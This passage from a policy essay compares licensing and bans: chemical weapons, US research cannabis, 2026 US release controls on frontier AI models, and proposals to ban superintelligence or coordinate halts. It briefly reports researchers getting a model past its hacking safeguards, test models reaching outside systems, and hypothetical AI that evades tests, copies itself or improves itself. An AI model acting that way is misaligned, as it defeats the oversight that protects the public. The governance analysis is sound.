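The one-tonne allowance is tiny by military standards. Members declared stockpiles of about 72,000 tonnes when they joined, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. A tonne could still kill a great many people, but it would not supply an army. The treaty can therefore prohibit the weapon and license a small amount of the chemical without much conflict.

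The Chemical Weapons Convention is weak against secret production, which inspections of licensed facilities can't detect. The OPCW's investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin bombs in 2017, after Syria had joined the treaty and given up its declared stockpile.

The treaty bans chemical weapons, but for protective and medical work it is one of the more permissive licences among these cases, because a laboratory that stays below the ceiling needs only its own government's approval. The ceiling would be hard to copy in rules for AI, because fifty grams of sarin are less dangerous than fifty tonnes, whereas a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights.

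### One farm for research cannabis

The University of Mississippi began growing cannabis for the US government in 1968. Two years later Congress put the drug in the most restricted legal class, and for the next half-century the Drug Enforcement Administration registered no other grower to supply researchers. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, which studies addiction, paid for the crop and distributed it.

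A scientist who wanted to give cannabis to patients needed study approval from the Food and Drug Administration, a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and cannabis from the National Institute on Drug Abuse. From 1999 to 2015, privately funded researchers also had to pass a Public Health Service review that applied to no other drug. The DEA said it licensed only one grower because a 1961 United Nations treaty requires a government agency to control cannabis farming. Britain, Canada and Israel were parties to the same treaty and licensed private growers.

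The monopoly's cannabis was weaker and less varied than what people were buying in states such as Colorado, so trials using it could reveal little about the products in common use. The institute's purpose was to study drug abuse, which made it an odd gatekeeper for research into medical benefits. Companies also couldn't develop a prescription drug from the university's plants, because regulators want the drug in the final trials to match the one that goes on sale, and the contract did not allow commercial supply. GW Pharmaceuticals grew its plants in Britain instead. In 2018 its epilepsy treatment, Epidiolex, became the first medicine made from the cannabis plant to win FDA approval.

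Sue Sisley, a doctor in Arizona, got FDA clearance in 2011 to test cannabis on veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. She treated her first patient in 2017, and complained that some of the cannabis arrived as mouldy green powder. The results came out in 2021, ten years after the clearance. They showed no significant advantage over a placebo, though better cannabis might not have changed that.

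Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to become a second grower. After a hearing, an administrative law judge recommended in 2007 that the DEA approve him, but the DEA refused in 2009. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013, twelve years after he applied.

The DEA invited new growers to apply in 2016. More than 30 did, but the agency approved none of them for nearly five years. Sisley's institute sued over the delay in 2019, and the DEA began to act only after a court ordered it to respond within 30 days. New rules took effect in January 2021, and that May the DEA told several applicants that it was ready to register them. The DEA now buys each crop from the growers, so the monopoly has moved from farming to wholesale. In 2022 Congress gave the DEA 60 days to approve a research application, refuse it or ask for more information.

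The old system allowed studies of cannabis as a drug of abuse, but licensed them slowly. It effectively barred anyone else from becoming a second grower or turning American-grown cannabis into a medicine, although no law explicitly banned either.

### The American release controls of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

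A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend their systems. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence for any such access "until further notice" (News Times, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

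Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no analysis that contradicts it.

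The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5, without a licence, to partners listed in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity.

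Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its launch, apparently the first such request to an American developer. OpenAI instead opened a limited preview on 26 June, with 20 partners according to The Stack, which cited Bloomberg. OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to this process becoming the "long-term default". After more testing by a Commerce Department centre, OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

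### Whether this was licensing

In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official denies that companies need government permission to release a model, insisting that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the decision is theirs alone. But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post from a week earlier in which Lutnick described his department working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

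Critics from several political camps think Lutnick's description is the accurate one. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calls the system "informal" licensing, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress agrees. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but points out that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

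In Anthropic's case, the dispute is fairly easy to settle. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic needed a licence from 12 to 30 June, and because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, the requirement was in effect a ban on release. Section 3(c) doesn't contradict this, because it limits what that section of the order authorises, and Lutnick relied on export-control law.

OpenAI's case is less clear, because it received a request that it could in theory have refused. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary route. A request backed by that threat is close to a licence, although a company that refused could make the government use its powers openly and defend them in court.

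The government might have lost a court challenge to the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's published opinions had long treated remote use of software as outside export control, and that the order's worldwide scope was unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the question.

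Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* points out that the controls covered only releases by American companies, so OpenAI could keep building its next model on the same schedule. If such delays continue, the public will use older models while developers keep newer ones to themselves. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access, which may have slowed some internal work, though only for two weeks.

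### What made each rule permissive or prohibitive

| Case | Published criteria | Deadline for a decision | Appeal | Who loses from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes, but "essential" research is open to interpretation | Review dates, with no fixed end | Only back to the Assembly | Two governments and a few researchers |
| Chemical agents | Yes, in grams, kilograms and litres | Notice periods; the OPCW gives no permission | None needed at the OPCW | Defence and medical laboratories |
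| Cannabis before 2021 | A general public-interest test | None | Yes, but it took years | Researchers, patients and would-be growers |
| American AI releases | No | None | No published process | Developers and their customers |

The administration finished its voluntary framework for AI releases in August and told companies that it would not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished in September. Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Developers that were not at the meeting therefore don't know what criteria their models would have to meet, and can't design for them.

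Anthropic also argued that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards is enough to recall it, nobody could release a new frontier model, because nobody can yet build safeguards that always hold. In the end, Lutnick accepted a filter that nearly always blocks one technique. It is unclear whether he would accept the same from the next applicant. Six days after the order, four members of Congress from both parties had asked him what the criteria were for restoring access, how long a decision would take and who would make it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). In August, five senators were still asking for criteria, timelines and a way to appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026).

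Licensing authorities need deadlines as well as published criteria. Craker knew the legal test, and a judge thought he had passed it, but the DEA had no deadline for deciding. It acted on the later applications only when a court imposed one. An appeal is also much less useful if the authority can take years over each stage, since an applicant may run out of money or retire. Delay would harm AI developers sooner, because a model would be obsolete after a two-year wait for a hearing.

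The rules also differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. The two laboratories keep their virus if the World Health Assembly can't agree, and the new facility opens if the OPCW does nothing for 180 days. But no new grower could plant a crop until the DEA acted, and Anthropic's models would have stayed offline as long as Lutnick's letter was in force. These defaults probably did more than the stated criteria to make the rules permissive or prohibitive.

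How long a licensing delay lasts may depend on whom it harms. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion. By its own account, the company had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Its co-founder met the Commerce Secretary in person, and the controls were lifted within 18 days. By contrast, 20 years passed between Craker's application and the first new growers. The patients who might have benefited from better research didn't know the delay affected them, and the DEA faced no consequences for it.

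Customers who depend on a model make it hard for an official to keep a ban in place, whether the ban is careless or justified. A licence to train would be decided before the model had any users, so a refusal would not take away a tool that a hospital or bank already relied on. The developer would still have investors and lobbyists, but the regulator could leave the application undecided for much longer than 18 days.

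## Comparing a strict licence with a ban

A regulator that leaves an application undecided for years stops the work, even if the law calls the system licensing. Some campaigners would rather prohibit the work outright and have drafted treaties and an American bill to do so. These texts are detailed enough to compare with a strict licence.

### What the 2025 draft agreement prohibits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI, would stop progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the agreement. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

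Besides limiting training runs and registering chips, the draft restricts research, for three reasons. Steady gains in efficiency would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of gains, as the Transformer did when, by one estimate, it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. And a different approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would achieve little.

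The ban would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. The drafters believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. States would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in medium-sized training runs, since these would suggest illegal research. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the ban to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and keep it for years.

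If a state outside the coalition began building superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The drafters admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets. A government could also misuse the power to track researchers. The drafters answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence.

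The draft agreement leaves the restart test open but suggests what it might contain:

- safety researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored development project exists and proceeds with caution.

World leaders could add other requirements, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. The monitored project would be much like MAGIC, so this ban might end with a licensed consortium. The ban's drafters and MAGIC's designers therefore disagree partly about when to set up the laboratory.

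### Who would govern a ban

Under the draft agreement, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would spread power more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Each member state would have one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. A council of 15 would supervise the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold permanent seats, and other states would be elected to the remaining ten.

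None of the council's 15 members has a veto. If the council can't agree on a change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six elected members could confirm a new training limit while all five permanent members stayed away. This avoids the deadlock that would be likely in a two-member council. But the United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a limit that both opposed would be very hard to enforce.

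The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore has the agency presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without its explicit authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. Such a training run is a violation whatever its purpose, as an illegal uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. The wording also seems to let the agency authorise work beyond the limits, which would in effect be a licence.

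Only member states could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. This would be stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left before testing a bomb. The annotations cite the international protocol against blinding laser weapons as an example of banning a technology early, but acknowledge that it doesn't stop anyone from developing or testing such a laser.

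### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's much shorter 2025 statement would allow development to restart only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It doesn't say who would judge whether either condition had been met, or how much agreement would be enough.

Researchers were far from such a consensus in 2023. In a survey that the draft agreement cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. If consensus meant that no more than 5 percent of researchers saw that much risk, most of the worried researchers would have to change their minds. Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. A developer could hire many of the experts, and campaigners could demand unanimity.

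People might reject superintelligence that works exactly as intended, for example because it would leave them without jobs or political influence. A safety case doesn't cover that objection, so a licensing authority that looks only at safety would have to approve the system anyway. A requirement for public support could prevent this.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 sets no conditions under which work on superintelligence could resume. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the ban as permanent, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it.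 Under those rules, a developer would have to submit a plan before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing the model to the public.

How the bill treats human-level AI depends on its definition of superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar defined it as any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, which would include AGI. Roll Call and Cappelletti describe the bill itself as covering systems that exceed human ability, so AI that only equals people might fall under the temporary pause instead.

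The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Deployment includes use inside the company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's text. One trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call lists others, including the capacity to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify the system's own functions.

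The bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have, and that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations. The objection seems sound, though much depends on how courts read words such as "automate" and "greatly". If the best existing models have a banned trait, the new department could license only weaker ones.

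The two kinds of ban also treat existing models differently. The draft agreement lets people keep running them, while the bill would make it illegal to possess any that has a precursor trait. Read literally, the bill would stop a safety researcher from using such a model to look for flaws in other models.

An American ban would not bind foreign developers. The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. By the draft agreement's estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause without such agreements. Even a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years before someone elsewhere reached the same point.

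Neither the US nor the Chinese government is close to a ban. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that President Trump met Xi Jinping in November and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A few days earlier, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but had not called for slowing down. In September, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

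### The comparison item by item

The table compares a ban with the strictest kind of licence, which lets a single consortium train a more capable model only after proving that the model is safe.

| Item | Strict licence for one consortium | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for outsiders | No top-tier training; registered chips | The same, usually with wider limits on research |
| Working project | Staff, chips and weights under guard | None |
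| Who must prove what | The consortium, that its next model is safe | Whoever wants to end the ban, that the restart test is met |
| Who decides | A regulator or board | Member states or a legislature |
| If a safety judgement is wrong | The consortium trains a dangerous model | Everyone whom the new rules allow to train may do so |
| Who gains from continuing work | The consortium's staff, owners and suppliers | Would-be developers and their investors |
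| How work restarts | The board approves a training run | States change the law, and then someone assembles a project |
| Benefits lost | Those of better general-purpose AI, until the proof succeeds | The same, until the ban ends |

For an unlicensed company in Paris or Bangalore, the two schemes are nearly identical. Under either one, it cannot train a top-tier model, and inspectors may visit its data centre. But the company may find a ban easier to accept, because its rivals cannot train one either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has always faced the complaint that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the others must renounce.

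Inspectors' work would also be easier under a ban. Any top-tier training run they found would be illegal, and so would developing more efficient training methods. Under a licence, some people can lawfully do both. A researcher who leaves the consortium takes what they learned there with them, and a supplier can say that a large order of chips is for the licensee.

Mistaken safety judgements are more likely if the board has to judge more often. Suppose a board wrongly approves one dangerous training run in every hundred that it considers. If the consortium proposes five dangerous runs a year, the board has 50 chances to make that mistake in ten years. The chance that it makes at least one is

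1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If states instead reviewed a ban once a year with the same error rate, they would have ten chances to make a wrong decision, and the probability of making at least one would be about 10 percent. The licence could still be safer if the consortium's evidence made errors much rarer. A wrong decision to end a ban might also let several developers start at once, unless the states had already agreed to admit only one.

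A licensing board can also mistakenly refuse a safe model that would have helped cure a disease. The consortium can reapply with better evidence a month later, whereas under a ban the model's supporters might have to wait for another treaty conference or persuade a new legislature.

An idle project also creates pressure to use it. At $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $1.75 billion a year. After several years, a finance minister will ask what the members are getting for the money. The scientists who best understand the evidence will work for the consortium, and their careers will depend on the next approval. WHO has faced a milder version of this problem with the two smallpox laboratories, whose staff often argue for keeping the virus.

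A ban leaves no licensed laboratory, but other groups still have a stake in how long it lasts. Companies that lost their business will lobby to end it, and an agency that employs thousands of chip inspectors has a reason to keep it going. If ending the ban too early could be fatal, the agency's interest is less dangerous than the companies', but it could delay useful AI long after researchers had solved the safety problem.

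### Ten years with the conditions unmet

Suppose a consortium and a ban begin on the same day with the same training limit, and nobody meets the conditions for ten years.

Ten years into the ban, people still use the models that existed when it began, in data centres that inspectors visit. The researchers who trained those models have had other jobs since then, and few younger researchers have trained anything comparable. Safety research may have continued, but only if someone funded it. The treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* lets states fund alignment research but doesn't require them to.

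The consortium still has its staff, a guarded data centre, the best weights available when it opened, and ten years of research on them. If it kept to a stop rule like MAGIC's, it has never trained a more capable model. But its researchers may have found much more efficient ways to train one. A stop rule that limits capability doesn't prevent this, because reaching the same ability with less computing doesn't exceed the limit.

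That difference could matter more than the chips. Suppose that, with the methods known at the start, developing a dangerous ability takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 20 times the compute used in Grok 4's training run. Nobody knows the real figure. The table shows how long 100,000 H100s, running at 30 percent of their peak speed, would need to develop that ability ten years later.

| Improvement in training methods | FLOP needed after ten years | Time on 100,000 H100s |
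|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁸ | 10.6 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 67 days |
| Threefold a year | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.6 hours |

Training the dangerous model would still take 10²⁸ FLOP if a ban stopped research on training methods, or if the licence limited the consortium to safety research and inspectors could enforce that limit. A consortium that improved its methods threefold a year, the rate assumed in the draft agreement for ordinary progress, could train the model in an afternoon. Its methods would probably improve more slowly, because some gains appear only in very large runs.

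Stolen methods would be as dangerous as stolen weights. After ten years of threefold annual improvement, someone with the consortium's methods could train the same model in about 13 months on 16 H100s, a cluster too small to require registration under the draft agreement. A consortium that waits for a proof of safety therefore has to control what its own researchers discover, or it will gradually undermine the limit on everyone else.

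The ban also has a weakness, because a state that broke it could use far more than 100,000 chips. At the same efficiency, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre could perform 10²⁸ operations in about eight and a half months. The draft agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using the AI they already have, but it acknowledges that this gives other states little time to react to a violation. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

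Approved work would also start sooner under a strict licence than after a ban. The consortium could start on the day its board agreed. After a ban, states would still have to decide who may build, recruit people whose skills were out of date, secure a site and train inspectors. This could easily take several years, though they could do much of it beforehand. The delay would help if the approval was a mistake, since someone might notice in time, but it would be harmful if the world suddenly needed a safe and capable model, for instance to defend against one built in secret.

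The drafters foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to choose between tolerating the risk and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A consortium would at least give them a supervised laboratory ready for that work. But it would also make it easier for them to abandon the licence conditions, and suspicion alone may be enough to persuade them.

### The argument against any exemption

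The draft agreement rejects both licensing and joint projects because "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values", and that includes regulators and international bodies. If that is right, it doesn't matter much whether a company, an army or a well-run consortium builds superintelligence, because even careful and honest people would be using methods that don't work.

Having one developer instead of five reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by an amount that depends on p, the chance that each developer would independently cause one.

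| Chance for each developer | Five developers | One licensee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4.9 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | 10 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.999 percent | 90 percent |

Reducing the number of developers to one removes most of the danger if p is small and hardly any if p is large. The drafters think AI developers are on course to build superintelligence well before they can align it, which implies a large p. Someone who thinks present methods nearly work will value an exclusive licence much more. If p is 10 percent, the licence removes three-quarters of the danger, but what remains is still more than any nuclear regulator would accept.

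A careful builder could lower p by going slowly, testing at each step and stopping early. The drafters doubt this would be enough, because the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure.

The argument is strongest against a consortium that may proceed on incomplete evidence. It is weaker against one that must prove safety before it trains anything more capable, because that consortium has no exemption until then. Critics can still object that the condition will be loosened, since the members will have spent billions, the staff will believe they are close, and someone will propose replacing "proof" with "reasonable confidence". A legislature could also relax a ban, but it would have to do so publicly and without a laboratory already waiting to begin.

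### Does the research need more capable models?

Supporters of a supervised project reply that a ban would stop the research that could allow the ban to be lifted. Separating the kinds of research involved helps to test this claim.

Mathematical work on what makes an AI system controllable needs few computers. Research on how existing models work internally needs their weights and enough chips to run them. Both would be possible under the draft agreement. Researchers could also train small models with deliberate flaws, such as a hidden goal, and check whether their tools find the flaws. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

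Research on safer training methods is harder to fit into a ban. If Anyone Builds It counts training algorithms, data selection and post-training among the methods used to create frontier models. That definition would include a new way to train a model to be honest. Under the draft agreement, medium-sized training runs may use only approved methods, so the new one would need approval before anyone could try it at that scale. The agency would need staff who can tell a safety improvement from a capability improvement, though many discoveries are both. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, for example, made chatbots better behaved and much more useful.

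AI could do some of the research. The drafters reply that early AGI systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Early systems might also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get honest work out of an uncooperative AI. These are good reasons not to rely entirely on automation, but weaker reasons to think it needs top-tier models, because existing ones already speed up AI research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Under the draft agreement, safety researchers could use models that existed when the ban began.

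The reply is most convincing for the last stage, when researchers need to know whether a method that works on today's models also works on stronger ones. They can test the method across a range of existing models and extrapolate. But work on weaker models cannot entirely rule out that a sufficiently capable model would recognise that it is being tested, or find ways around the method that no weaker model could.

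The restart tests have the same problem. The draft agreement requires a years-long record of success and agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. If researchers may study only existing models, the record will provide little evidence about stronger ones. The states would then have to end the ban based on an extrapolation, keep it forever, or allow a few experiments above the ban's limit.

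A ban could allow those experiments without a permanent top-tier laboratory. For instance, if researchers showed for five years that a method worked on every existing model, the states might authorise one training run with three times the computing. An international team would carry it out at an isolated site, test the result and seal the weights. If the method failed, the limit would stay the same. Each experiment would still carry some risk, because a small increase in capability could bring a large increase in danger.

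Most of the research that would justify ending a ban could therefore begin without top-tier models, and much of it has hardly started. That weakens the case for a consortium that trains more capable models now. It also supports funding a large safety laboratory under either scheme. The annotated treaty leaves that funding to voluntary contributions. The case for top-tier work gets stronger only when researchers have a method that has passed every test they can run on models below the top tier.

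### Red lines instead of a joint laboratory

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* proposes starting with a treaty that prohibits certain kinds of AI, and leaving out the laboratory. Such prohibitions, often called red lines, name something that nobody may build or do, such as an AI that copies itself to other computers without permission. They apply equally to companies and governments.

States could agree on a red line without first deciding who owns the consortium, where it is based and how many votes each member has. There would also be no single store of the most capable weights to steal. A government could adopt red lines one at a time. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. According to Reason, he thinks it might attract some Republican votes. Such a red line would affect Chinese companies too. Zhipu,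 which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

The six precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act show how hard the drafting is. If the law forbids a model that can greatly accelerate research, an inspector has to measure that ability, and the developer finds out whether the model has it only after training. A red line on conduct is easier to enforce. For example, a law could forbid a developer to let an AI system start a training run, or change another model's weights, unless a named person has approved it. Inspectors could compare the approvals with the data centre's records. People could still approve everything the AI proposed, so a drafter might also limit the number of such runs per company.

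Red lines may allow many developers to come close to building the forbidden system. If twenty companies can each train a model that is almost able to improve itself, one discovery or one change of government could be enough for a developer to cross the line. A training limit like the draft agreement's would keep them further from that point, but it would also prevent many harmless uses. Red lines also don't provide for safety research, which states would have to fund separately.

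States could still set up a joint laboratory later. If they had already agreed on what nobody may build, and had inspectors checking it, they would know much more about whether they could trust one another to run a laboratory together. If they began with the laboratory, they would have to agree on those limits and work out whether they could trust one another while they were already hiring its staff.

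## Whether fewer developers make a halt easier

Licences and most red lines allow developers to keep training, so someone may have to stop them partway. A halt stops top-tier training by all permitted developers, either for a set time or until they pass a restart test. People who favour one consortium or a short list of licensees often argue that a halt would be easier with fewer developers. This is true of only some parts of a halt.

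### The steps of a halt

Before a halt, someone has to notice the danger, and this is more likely with more developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems. An incident at one company might be due to a careless engineer, but incidents at three suggest a fault in the models or in how developers test them. A single licensee would have no other developer's incidents to compare with its own.

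A halt requires all the developers to agree to stop. If each developer independently agrees with probability 0.9, the probability that all n agree is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.81 for two developers, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

Deciding which training runs a halt covers takes longer than stopping them, since staff only have to save the weights and idle the chips. Ten developers with different designs will argue about whose model resembles the dangerous one. A single licensee can stop all its runs without settling that question.

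Developers also need to check that the others have stopped. If each developer inspects all the others, three developers need six sets of inspections and ten need 90. A shared inspectorate cuts this to one set per developer. Even a single licensee needs inspectors to confirm that nobody outside the scheme is training.

Finally, all developers have to stay stopped until the restart test is met, and each extra developer adds to the risk that one will restart early. The table uses invented numbers for three of the steps. Each developer has a 50 percent chance of noticing the danger, a 90 percent chance of agreeing to stop, and a 5 percent chance of restarting too soon in the first year.

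| Step | One licensee | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the danger | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Everyone agrees to stop | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| Nobody restarts early | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| All of these happen | 43% | 55% | 21% |

Three licensees do best here. If each developer noticed the danger 80 percent of the time, a single licensee would do best, with a 68 percent chance of a halt against 62 percent for three. One and three licensees do equally well when each developer has about a 71 percent chance of noticing, so the case for a monopoly depends a good deal on how well the sole developer monitors itself.

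### Why the decisions are not independent

Real developers would look at the same evidence and answer to some of the same governments and investors. Suppose the evidence has an 80 percent chance of being convincing, and each developer agrees to halt with 99 percent probability if it is and 54 percent if it isn't. Each still agrees 90 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all ten agree rises to 72 percent, from 35 percent if they decided independently. Clear evidence may therefore matter more than having few developers.

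The decisions also depend on one another in a way that makes a halt harder. If nine of ten developers stop, the tenth can win their customers and hire their frustrated staff. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every developer sets that condition and none can verify the others, none of them will stop, even though they would all like to.

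A developer that stops alone quickly falls behind its rivals. Felstead cites a finding by METR that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a developer paused for six months, its rivals' systems would by the end be handling tasks 2.8 times as long. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, but if both carry on, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

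### Small groups in theory and in the laboratory

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a group will pay for something that benefits everyone in it if the member's own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose that stopping costs a developer $10 billion and reduces the losses that all developers together expect from an accident by $30 billion. If there are two equal developers, each one's share of that reduction is $15 billion, so it will stop even if the other carries on. If there are ten, the share falls to $3 billion, which is less than the cost of stopping, so each waits for another to stop.

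The argument applies only partly to AI. Most of the people an accident would hurt don't own a share in any developer, so even a monopoly would halt too rarely if it counted only its own losses. Olson also treated firms that restrict their output as a special case, because they usually need every competitor to join. One holdout can take the sales that the others give up, so it can demand a great deal for its cooperation. Similarly, cutting the number of developers from ten to three removes seven possible holdouts from a halt, but any of the remaining three can still wreck it.

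In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how the number of firms in a market affects output. Players ran firms in markets of two, three, four or five. In each of 25 rounds, they chose how much to produce without talking to each other. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. A group would have earned the most by producing 49.5 units in total. Players who each maximised their own profit should, in theory, have produced a total of 66 units in markets of two, 74 in markets of three, 79 in markets of four and 82.5 in markets of five. At 99 units, nobody would have made a profit.

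Some pairs held back and produced less than 66. Groups of three produced about what the theory predicts. Groups of four and five never held back together, and some came close to 99.

A developer that trains more slowly is a little like a firm that limits its output, so this is some evidence that unspoken restraint breaks down at around three or four competitors. AI already has three clear leaders in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the players could work out everyone's total output from the price, while AI developers have no such way to track secret training runs, and no player risked a catastrophe by producing too much.

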